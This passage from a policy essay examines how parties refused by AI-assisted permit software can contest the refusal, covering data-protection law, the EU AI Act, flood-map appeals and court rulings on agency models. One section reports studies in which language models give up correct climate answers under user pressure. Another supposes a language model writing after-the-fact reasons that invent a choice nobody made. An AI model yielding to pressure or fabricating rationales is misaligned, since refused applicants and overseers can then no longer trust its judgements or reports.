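The directive does not affect other claims under national law, but those may not help the factory much. In England, for example, a public body does not owe damages merely because its decision was unlawful. If the faulty update caused the refusal, the factory might get a new decision but would usually have to bear the cost of the delay. The authority could offer to pay that cost when its own software is at fault, and recover the money from the supplier under their contract. This would give the authority and the supplier a reason to look for false blocks.

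## What can a refused party demand?

The factory could trace its refusal to a faulty software update only because it had obtained the authority's file. If it had received only a letter saying "refused on environmental grounds", it would have had no reason to suspect the weights. A refused party needs more than the stated grounds to contest a refusal based on a projection.

| What the factory needs | What it would get in the licence case |
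|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that software recommended the refusal |
| The deciding reason | A 12.2% chance of failure, of which Model E contributes 8 points |
| The model version and inputs | Evidence that an update had replaced the modellers' weights with equal ones |
| The threshold | 8%, which the modellers' own figure of 6.3% would have passed |
| The spread between models | The fact that three of the five estimates are below 8% |
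| A way to submit rival evidence | A chance to drill for clay and have the results counted |
| A reviewer able to change the outcome | Someone who can grant the licence |

Most laws on automated decisions provide some of these things, but they were drafted with people refused loans or benefits in mind. They mostly don't cover a company refused because of a projection for a whole region.

### Data protection law

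The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants the best-developed rights. Under Article 22, people can generally object to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision, they can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an authority to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a bank that had refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

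In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian woman had failed an automated credit check for a cheap phone contract, and the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not explain why, partly to protect its trade secrets. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the court's requirement that the company explain "the procedure and principles" it had actually applied. The court thought it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, but handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

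An explanation of that kind would help the factory. With the models weighted equally, the average would fall below 8 per cent if Model E's estimate were below 19 per cent instead of 40. If the notice included this, the factory would know that the case depends on one model and that it would be worth paying to drill to look for the clay in that model.

The GDPR protects only individuals, and only in relation to their personal data, so the factory's owners cannot use it on the company's behalf. A farmer who applies for a licence in her own name is in a slightly better position, because her application is personal data and she could ask how the authority used it. But the five models of the rock under the valley are not about her, so the authority could argue that it does not have to explain them.

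British law is now more permissive, and its protections also cover only individuals. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked.

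### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act looks more promising because it does not depend on personal data. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person affected by certain high-risk AI systems demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A company might argue that its freedom to conduct a business is a fundamental right.

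The factory would probably lose anyway, because the right in Article 86 covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The closest entry to the licence case covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including the water supply. Draft European Commission guidelines interpret this entry narrowly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Software that decides who may pump an aquifer is probably not a component of a water supply. Even if a court decided that it was, the factory would still lose, because Article 86 excludes that entry. Refused applicants could still complain to a regulator if they thought someone had broken the Act, but a regulator that enforces the Act cannot grant a water licence. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that companies as well as individuals have this right to complain.

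The start date is also confusing, because the right to an explanation formally exists now but has little to apply to until December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026 and that the amendments of that summer did not change this. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) does not touch Article 86, but it postpones the rules that determine which listed systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A water authority that installs a gatekeeper today and leaves its design alone may therefore owe nobody an Article 86 explanation until August 2030, when the factory's licence would have been well into its fourth year.

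### What a company can use instead

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects companies as well as people. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing what the party stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much it would burden the government.

Teachers in Houston used this right to challenge the secret algorithm, owned by a private company, that their school district used to rate them. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim go ahead because they had no way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. But the right protects only something a party already has or is entitled to. A plant's operator can normally claim it when an agency revokes the plant's licence, but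 an applicant for a new factory licence normally cannot if officials are free to refuse it. If the agency is federal, the Administrative Procedure Act still entitles the applicant to a brief statement of the grounds for refusal.

Older laws that don't mention AI may be more useful to the factory. In the EU and Britain, any person or company can ask a public authority for the environmental information it holds. This includes the economic analyses and assumptions behind environmental measures, as well as data on water and land. An authority may withhold some material, such as unfinished documents or a supplier's confidential information, but it must consider the public interest in releasing it. In England, a company refused a licence to take water can also appeal to the environment secretary, who may decide the application afresh.

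| Source of the right | Who can use it | Does it help the factory? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and the UK's 2025 act | Individuals, for their personal data | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by listed high-risk systems, except in critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| US due process | People and companies with an existing entitlement | Only if it already has a licence |
| Environmental information laws | Anyone | Yes, to get data and assumptions |
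| English licensing appeals | Refused applicants | Yes, to get a new decision |

The factory could therefore get most of what it needs under two ordinary laws if a public body refused it. Neither law applies if a private bank's AI declines a loan because of the same projection. But American credit law already lets both businesses and consumers obtain the specific reasons for a refused loan, and legislators could extend that rule to permits and payments.

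None of these rights gives a company a method for proving a model wrong. Homeowners and cities in the United States have decades of practice at this.

### Appeals against flood maps

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses models to map areas with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. Owners of buildings in these areas generally have to buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. Owners can object in two main ways.

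An owner who thinks a building is on higher ground than FEMA's flood map suggests can ask for a Letter of Map Amendment without disputing the flood model. A surveyor measures the height of the ground, and FEMA compares it with the modelled flood level. FEMA charges nothing, though the surveyor may cost several hundred dollars or more. FEMA normally decides within 60 days of receiving all the data.

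Disputing the model is much harder. When FEMA proposes new flood levels, a community has 90 days to appeal. It must show that the levels are scientifically or technically incorrect, using its own data and analysis, certified by an engineer or surveyor. FEMA treats a letter that only says the street has never flooded as a comment, not an appeal. If FEMA and the community still disagree, the community can ask for an independent panel of experts, most of whom it chooses from a list. The panel's finding is normally binding, though FEMA can reject it if following it would leave a substantial flood risk off the map.

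New York City won an appeal against FEMA's flood maps. In 2015 it argued that errors in how FEMA had modelled tides and winter storms had raised the projected flood levels by more than two feet in places, wrongly putting about 26,000 buildings and 170,000 residents in the high-risk zone. FEMA agreed in 2016 to redraw the maps, but the new ones were still not in force in 2024. Few towns could have paid for the modelling behind such an appeal, and a single factory would find it hard too.

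Appeals can also remove protection that people turn out to need. After an appeal in 2013, FEMA took 15 buildings at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp in Texas, out of its high-risk flood zone. It removed another 15 at a neighbouring site in 2019 and 2020. In July 2025 a flood killed 27 campers and counsellors. It is unclear whether the camp would have acted differently if the buildings had stayed in the zone. But only the owner and FEMA take part in such an appeal, and nobody represents the people who will sleep in the buildings. If the factory appeals, the authority should notify the farms and towns that share the aquifer and let them see and respond to the evidence.

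### Wildfire scores and Zillow

Since 2022, California has required home insurers that use wildfire risk scores to set prices to tell customers their score, explain it, and say what work on the property would improve it. Customers can appeal, and the insurer must acknowledge the appeal within 10 days and decide it within 30.

This free procedure provides notice, a reason and a deadline, which is more than the factory would get under the AI Act. But the insurer judges the appeal, and the rule concerns prices, so winning does not oblige the insurer to offer a policy. Homeowners can show that they have replaced a wooden roof or cleared the brush, but not that the model exaggerates how fast fire spreads through the canyon. State experts review the models separately, and in 2025 they finished reviewing the first wildfire catastrophe models that insurers may use to set rates. There seem to be no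 public figures on how many homeowners appeal or how many succeed, so it is hard to say how well the procedure works.

The division of labour is still sensible, because it would be wasteful for 1,000 applicants to each hire a hydrologist to examine the same five models. A water authority could have independent experts review the models every few years, with applicants and neighbours free to submit evidence. Individual appeals could then concentrate on local facts, such as the presence of clay.

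Without such a procedure, people who think a score is wrong can only try to get rid of it. In September 2024 the property website Zillow began showing climate-risk scores from First Street, a company that models floods, fires and other hazards for individual homes. Estate agents and homeowners complained that the scores were hurting sales and that they had no way to correct them. A large Californian listings service questioned the high flood scores of homes in places that had not flooded for decades. Zillow removed the scores from its listings in November 2025 and replaced them with a link to First Street's website.

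First Street defended its models, and a home that has not flooded in 40 years is weak evidence against them. A home with a 1 per cent annual chance of flooding has a 67 per cent chance of staying dry that long. The complaints never established which scores were wrong, and buyers lost the accurate scores along with any mistaken ones. A good appeals process would have produced a better result.

### Can an AI hear the appeal?

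A study that UNESCO and University College London presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 is a strong reason not to let an AI decide appeals, whether or not applicants can explain in a chat what is wrong. Authorities with hundreds of appeals will be tempted to do so.

Researchers challenged 15 language models on climate science questions the models had answered correctly. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, then presented fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way, and that some eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement,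 before the user had offered any credentials or evidence.

Other parts of the study, which covered up to 33 models, are just as relevant to an appeal.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions, best models | 88–96% |
| Judging whether evidence supports a claim, best models | 71–77% |
| Judging how two climate policies work together, average | 33.8% |

Deciding an appeal largely means judging evidence. The factory might also propose a stop line combined with equipment to recycle water, and the authority would then need to know how the two interact. The UNESCO study checked AI models' answers to 656 climate policy questions against a simulation tool called En-ROADS. Random guessing would have scored 33.3 per cent (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*). The applicant's language could also matter, because average accuracy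 was 88.6 per cent in English but 78.3 per cent in Swahili.

The study's challenges were all false, so a model was always wrong to change its answer, but a refused party's challenge may be right. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) criticises the usual measure of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, because it counts every changed answer alike, whether the model corrected a mistake or wrongly gave in to the user. Suppose an authority tests two AI reviewers on 100 appeals, 30 of which identify a real error.

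| | Reversals of the 30 wrong refusals | Reversals of the 70 correct refusals | Total reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Second reviewer | 9 | 21 | 30 |

Both appeal processes reverse 30 per cent of refusals, but in the second, the factory's chance of success doesn't depend on the merit of its appeal.

Huang and Zhang tested eleven leading models on moral dilemmas and arithmetic, not climate science. They compared each model's answer after a user objected with its answer in the same conversation without the objection. On moral questions, a mildly worded contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model had been almost evenly divided than when it had been certain. A model is likely to be similarly divided over a contested projection. One model, GPT-5-mini, changed its verdict 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite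 view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user just expressed doubt. An applicant who knew this would assert that the licence is safe rather than ask whether the model is sure.

Some models are harder to sway. Anthropic's Opus 5 did not change its position on the moral questions, however close they were. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three open models did not shift towards false balance when users expressed doubt about settled science. Expressing doubt is milder than the UNESCO study's repeated challenges backed by invented evidence, which may explain some of the difference in results. An authority should therefore test the specific model it plans to use under the kind of pressure that applicants and their lawyers will apply.

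It should also test what happens when the neighbours object. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates correct answers that become wrong under pressure from those that only become uncertain. Under a worst-case rule, added uncertainty favours refusal, so a neighbour might block the factory just by raising doubts, without persuading the AI that it is dangerous.

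An AI can still help with an appeal by checking that the drilling report is complete, extracting the measurements, rerunning the five groundwater models with them and showing how the estimate changes. If the factory's arguments can affect the result only through data that the models use, the factory gains nothing by persisting. A person should then decide any questions the data cannot settle, such as whether six boreholes are enough.

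### Do human reviewers correct the machine?

A right to human review is worth little if reviewers mostly confirm what the software recommends. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Students with only ordinary instruments responded correctly to 97 per cent of the important events. Those who also had an automated aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, although they had the same instruments.

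Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state later found that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 accusations made by the software alone were wrong. Staff were involved in about 22,000 more, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference does not measure how much the staff helped, but it does show that error rates can remain very high even with human involvement.

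People do better when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault once made some of these scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were more likely to overrule a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

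New evidence can also change the result. In 2023, private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the US health programme for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research group KFF. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People presumably appeal when their case is strong, so this does not mean that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Many of the refusals also did not involve AI. But nobody contested almost nine in ten refusals, and some of those would surely have been reversed on appeal. An authority should therefore review a random sample of refusals that nobody has appealed.

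For the factory, the reviewer should be someone who did not sign the original refusal. They should read the five estimates, the weights and the drilling results, and write down a provisional view before seeing the software's recommendation. This would take perhaps an extra hour or two for a decision worth £40 million.

The authority can also measure whether its reviewers notice mistakes. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The authority could similarly slip 20 invented files into a year's appeals, each with a planted error such as the wrong weights or a loss the software discounted twice. If the reviewers catch only five, the fact that they upheld the factory's refusal is weak evidence that it was right.

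## When do courts overturn restrictions based on models?

If the water authority's reviewer upholds the refusal, the factory can go to court. Judges ask whether the law allows a refusal at that level of risk, whether the model suits the case, and whether the authority disclosed its assumptions and answered objections. European judges also ask whether the refusal was proportionate. Judges do not usually rerun the groundwater models or choose between them. Agencies that lose have usually misread the law or failed to explain a number.

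### Deference to predictions

American judges are most deferential on scientific and technical matters, as Adler (2021) notes in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected that this kept the boards from considering the uncertainty when deciding whether to license a particular plant.

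The Court sided with the Commission without dissent. The Commission had published the main ways water might get into a burial site, and its staff had estimated how often some of them would occur. They estimated, for example, that a large enough meteor would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. The Commission had also offset the optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases would escape before anyone sealed the site. The Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

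The Commission won because it had disclosed the uncertainty, even though it hadn't resolved it. The Court also let it apply one assumption to every plant, because the question of where the waste would end up was the same for all of them. A water authority could use that argument to apply one rainfall projection to all its licences, but not to assume that every valley has compacting clay beneath it. The Commission's assumption made plants easier to license, so deference to a prediction doesn't always favour caution.

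### A projection that reality had already passed

In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, considered limits on nitrogen oxides from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set each state's limit by projecting how much fuel its power plants would burn in 2007. It started with the amount they burned in 1995 or 1996 and applied a growth rate from 1996 onwards, but that rate came from a model of 2001 to 2010.

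Suppose a state's plants burned 100 units of fuel in 1996, and the model projects growth of 0.5 per cent a year after 2001. The EPA's method applies that rate from 1996, which gives about 106 units for 2007. But if fuel use grew by 4 per cent a year at first, it would reach 108 units by 1998. In Michigan and West Virginia, plants did burn more fuel in 1998 than the EPA had projected for 2007.

The EPA also had projections for the missing years, but it never explained why it used them to estimate the cost of the limits and not to set the limits. The court accepted the model, although several states preferred their own projections. It sent the growth rates back to the EPA for an explanation.

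The EPA kept the same growth rates but explained them more fully, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the explanation in *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The EPA said that adding more years would have forced it to simplify the model elsewhere, and showed that fuel use had sometimes fallen for several years in a row. By 2001, Michigan's fuel use was 8.7 per cent below the 2007 projection. The two states and the power companies that sued also disputed the EPA's assumptions about electricity demand, but the court refused to consider this objection because nobody had raised it in the original proceedings.

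Even if the factory wins a case like this, the authority could refuse again and give better reasons. The factory should raise every objection to the models with the authority at the start, because a court may not consider new ones.

A model can also be wrong for the case at hand. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the same court rejected the EPA's use of a general air-pollution model for an industrial chemical because the model bore no rational relationship to how that chemical behaves. This is a promising argument against an off-the-shelf gatekeeper. If a supplier built Model D for sandy ground and the valley is fractured limestone, the factory has a much stronger case than if it merely finds Model A more convincing.

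### Likely harm and worst-case harm

Two American fishing cases show how much can depend on one word in a statute. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley* (2000) concerned summer flounder, which fishermen had severely depleted. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to set a quota that would "assure" fishing stayed below a target rate. It chose 18.52 million pounds, which it estimated had an 18 per cent chance of meeting the target. A scientific monitoring committee had recommended 14.645 million pounds, which had a 50 per cent chance.

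The NRDC objected that the quota was too weak, and the court agreed. It held that "assure" required at least a 50 per cent chance of success, and remarked that anyone could be confident in a measure four times as likely to fail as to succeed only in "Superman Comics' Bizarro world". The Service had pointed to two extra protections, a larger mesh for nets and a limit on catches. It had not analysed the benefits of the larger mesh. The catch limit had since become voluntary, and the Service had already counted part of its effect when it estimated the quota's chance of success at 18 per cent.

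A court can therefore hold an agency to a probability it has published. The regional fishery council also pressed the National Marine Fisheries Service for a quota with a 3 per cent chance of success. The National Academies' *Science and Its Role in the National Marine Fisheries Service* (2002) uses the case to show how hard this system makes it for the Service to apply scientific advice.

Two decades later, the Service lost a case for being too cautious. *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (D.C. Circuit, 2023) concerned the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 370 remained. Some whales die tangled in fishing gear, but investigators usually cannot tell which country the gear came from, and many deaths go unseen. The Service attributed to American fisheries half of the deaths from gear of unknown origin and half of the unseen deaths. It concluded that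 the lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade, although investigators had traced only two deaths to American gear in nine years. It then projected the whale population over 50 years using worst-case values, and acknowledged that the results "very likely" overstated the chance of decline.

The lobstermen objected that the legal test was whether the fishery was "likely" to jeopardise the species. The Service replied that Congress wanted it to give the whales the benefit of the doubt, and cited a sentence in a 1979 congressional report. The court held that "likely" means more likely than not and that a sentence in a report is not law. It reasoned that Congress says so explicitly when it wants precaution, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires an "adequate margin of safety" for air quality standards. The judges added that restrictions have worst cases too, since closing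 a fishery can destroy thousands of jobs.

The difference between likely and worst-case harm would decide the factory's case, too.

| What the law requires for a refusal | Estimate of 6.3% | Estimate of 12.2% | Estimate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is more likely than not | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| The expected loss exceeds the benefit | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
| There is a plausible threat with some evidence behind it | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

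If the law allowed a refusal only when harm was likely, the factory would get its licence even if everyone accepted Model E, so the argument over weights would not matter. An authority that wants to use an 8 per cent threshold therefore needs a law that lets it act on risks well below 50 per cent.

The lobster ruling still allows the Service to use predictive models to judge whether a species is in jeopardy, although *Turning Tides*, a critical note on the case, says otherwise. The court promised to defer to predictions that rest on accepted scientific methods, but forbade the Service from tilting them towards one side. The critics are right to worry about deep uncertainty, however. Citing Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, the court said that the Service must disregard any effect it cannot make a reasoned prediction of, which makes permission easier to get when less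 is known about a danger.

The Service also argued that its conclusion would stand without the presumption in the whales' favour. The court disagreed because nobody could know which assumptions the Service would have made otherwise. A water authority would have the same difficulty if its modellers had hidden their caution in the weight they gave Model E.

### What changed with the end of Chevron

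Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means.

*Loper Bright* has less effect on how courts treat agencies' models than on how they treat agencies' readings of statutes. In *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, published shortly before the ruling, Hammond (2024) points out that courts use "expertise" to mean several things, including familiarity with a statute, skill at making policy and scientific competence. The ruling mainly removes deference to agencies' familiarity with a statute. In a 2025 case about the environmental review of a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court again told judges to defer to agencies' factual and predictive judgements.

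An American water authority could not expect a judge to accept its view that a 12 per cent chance counts as "likely", but it could still expect deference on whether the chance is 12 per cent or 6. If the statute expressly let the authority decide what margin of safety is adequate, judges would have to respect its choice within reasonable limits. Even under *Chevron*, agencies sometimes lost disputes over the meaning of words. The Service lost the flounder case and, a year before *Chevron* fell, the lobster case.

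### Precaution in European courts

European Union law makes precaution much easier to defend. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer objected that nobody had proved this and that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk.

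The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that governments may act before a danger is fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They can depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The court also said that a company cannot be expected to prove zero risk, because nobody can. The factory's case would therefore depend on whether there was any geological evidence of clay.

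In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021), the EU's highest court upheld restrictions on neonicotinoid pesticides. The European Food Safety Authority had identified high risks to bees from some uses and gaps in the data on others. Bayer argued that the Commission had acted on an incomplete assessment. The court replied that governments cannot be required to complete an exhaustive assessment before taking precautions, because precaution is for cases where the science is uncertain.

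But on the day in May 2018 when the General Court upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, it also struck down most of the Commission's restrictions on another pesticide, fipronil. The Commission had not compared the costs of the restrictions with the costs of doing nothing, although its own guidance on precaution required it to examine both. The water authority would be vulnerable to the same objection because it counted refusal as costing nothing.

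English judges have been reluctant to second-guess precautions during an emergency. In *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2020), the businessman Simon Dolan challenged England's first lockdown, which followed projections that hospitals would be overwhelmed. He argued that ministers lacked the power to impose it and had ignored the uncertainty of the science and the harm the lockdown would do. The Court of Appeal held that public health law gave them the power. It refused a full hearing on his other arguments, partly because new rules had replaced the old ones and partly because balancing such harms was a political judgement for which ministers answered to Parliament. Germany's Constitutional Court gave the German parliament similar latitude over the "emergency brake" Covid restrictions.

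The lockdown is a poor precedent for a 30-year refusal because ministers had to act within days and the regulations required them to review the restrictions every few weeks. An authority that took six months over the factory's application and had no plan to review its decision could hardly claim the same latitude.

### When a contested model lifts a restriction

Agencies also use disputed models to remove restrictions. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" required it to limit emissions from new vehicles. In July 2025 it proposed to withdraw the finding. According to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, the proposal relied mainly on a report that five scientists known for contrarian views on climate change wrote for the Department of Energy.

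The report argued that climate models offer little guidance because their estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide range from 1.8 to 5.7°C. Models do produce that range, but the IPCC had already used other evidence to narrow the estimate. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of the report. In September 2025 the National Academies concluded that the evidence behind the 2009 finding had grown stronger.

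The final rule of February 2026 no longer relied on the report. According to *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules* (Jones, 2026), the rule repealed the finding and the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles but kept limits on other pollutants. The repeal took effect on 20 April. The EPA now argues mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change. It also argues that such regulation would be futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate by 2100.

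*Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, finds potential tension with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The Court also rejected the EPA's argument that American vehicles contributed too little to global warming for Massachusetts to have grounds to sue.

The argument about futility also rests on a model, which the challengers say the EPA changed without disclosing the change. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes a motion of 29 July by some 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups, which says that the final rule contained a new analysis with "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". The banks made a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve's stress tests. The challengers asked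 the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo the analysis. Menton, who supports the repeal, calls their reason "beyond trivial" and suspects they want to delay the case until there is a new president.

The complaint has some merit, because American courts have long required agencies to explain the assumptions behind their models, but it may not be enough to win. In the West Virginia case, the EPA had wrongly denied the states a chance to comment on new data. The court still upheld the limits because the states could not show a substantial likelihood that their comments would have changed the result. Even if the EPA loses on futility, it could also still win on its reading of the Clean Air Act. A later administration could not then restore the vehicle limits simply by reading the same law differently, because judges would already have settled its meaning.

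The challengers in the case include an electric-vehicle trade association and 18 young people (Harvard EELP). Sixteen health and environmental groups also asked the EPA in April to reconsider the repeal (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026), and in June such groups sued over the procedure the EPA had followed (Chemnick, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of climate regulation, complains that by mid-August the court had still not decided the preliminary motions or set a timetable for the main arguments. That delay made a ruling on the repeal itself unlikely before 2027.

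Since 1983, American courts have applied the same basic test to repealing a rule as to making one. Deference to predictions can therefore protect an agency that chose its model to suit its conclusion, whether it wanted more regulation or less. The Harvard EELP's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) suggests asking whether the decision calls for expertise, whether the agency has that expertise, whether it consulted relevant experts, whether it can give scientific reasons for departing from their advice, and whether it left a traceable record. Judges could ask the same questions of a water authority that relies on an AI gatekeeper. An authority that had replaced its hydrologists with the software would struggle to show that it had the relevant expertise.

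### Reasons written after the refusal

Suppose the gatekeeper refuses the factory in a one-line notice. After the factory sues, a language model writes ten pages of reasons for the refusal. The estimate of 12.2 per cent came from the faulty update, but the language model writes that the authority gave Model E extra weight as a precaution. That explanation is consistent with the estimate, but nobody at the authority had made that choice.

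The ten pages would probably not persuade a court to uphold the refusal. American courts have held since the 1940s that they may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, and the Service lost the lobster case partly for that reason. EU institutions must normally give their reasons along with the decision. English judges let an authority clarify its reasons later but are reluctant to let it replace them.

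The refusal would fail most clearly on disclosure, because the factory could not have objected to assumptions it had never seen. It might still pass the test of whether the model suits the valley if the authority had kept the version and inputs that the gatekeeper used, since hydrologists could check those at any time. Judges can decide whether the law allows precaution by reading the statute, but an American authority must also show that it meant to be cautious when it refused.

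A court could sometimes find a block proportionate for reasons given only after the decision. In British human rights cases, judges look at a decision's effect on the person rather than how the authority reached it, though they give the authority's view less weight if it never considered proportionality. This is more likely to matter when an authority revokes an existing licence, because a company that has only applied for one usually has no property right to defend.

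The authority can avoid much of this trouble by recording its reasons before it sends the refusal. The record should contain the estimate, the weights, the threshold, the factory's objections, the answers to them, and the name of the official who adopted the reasons. A language model could later turn that record into readable prose without adding new reasons. In the factory's case, an accurate record would show that the weights were wrong, and the authority would probably lose, as it should.

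Even then, the court would normally send the application back instead of granting the licence. The authority could correct the weights, get 6.3 per cent and approve the pumping. It could also refuse again for a new reason, if the law allowed it and an official had considered that reason before deciding.
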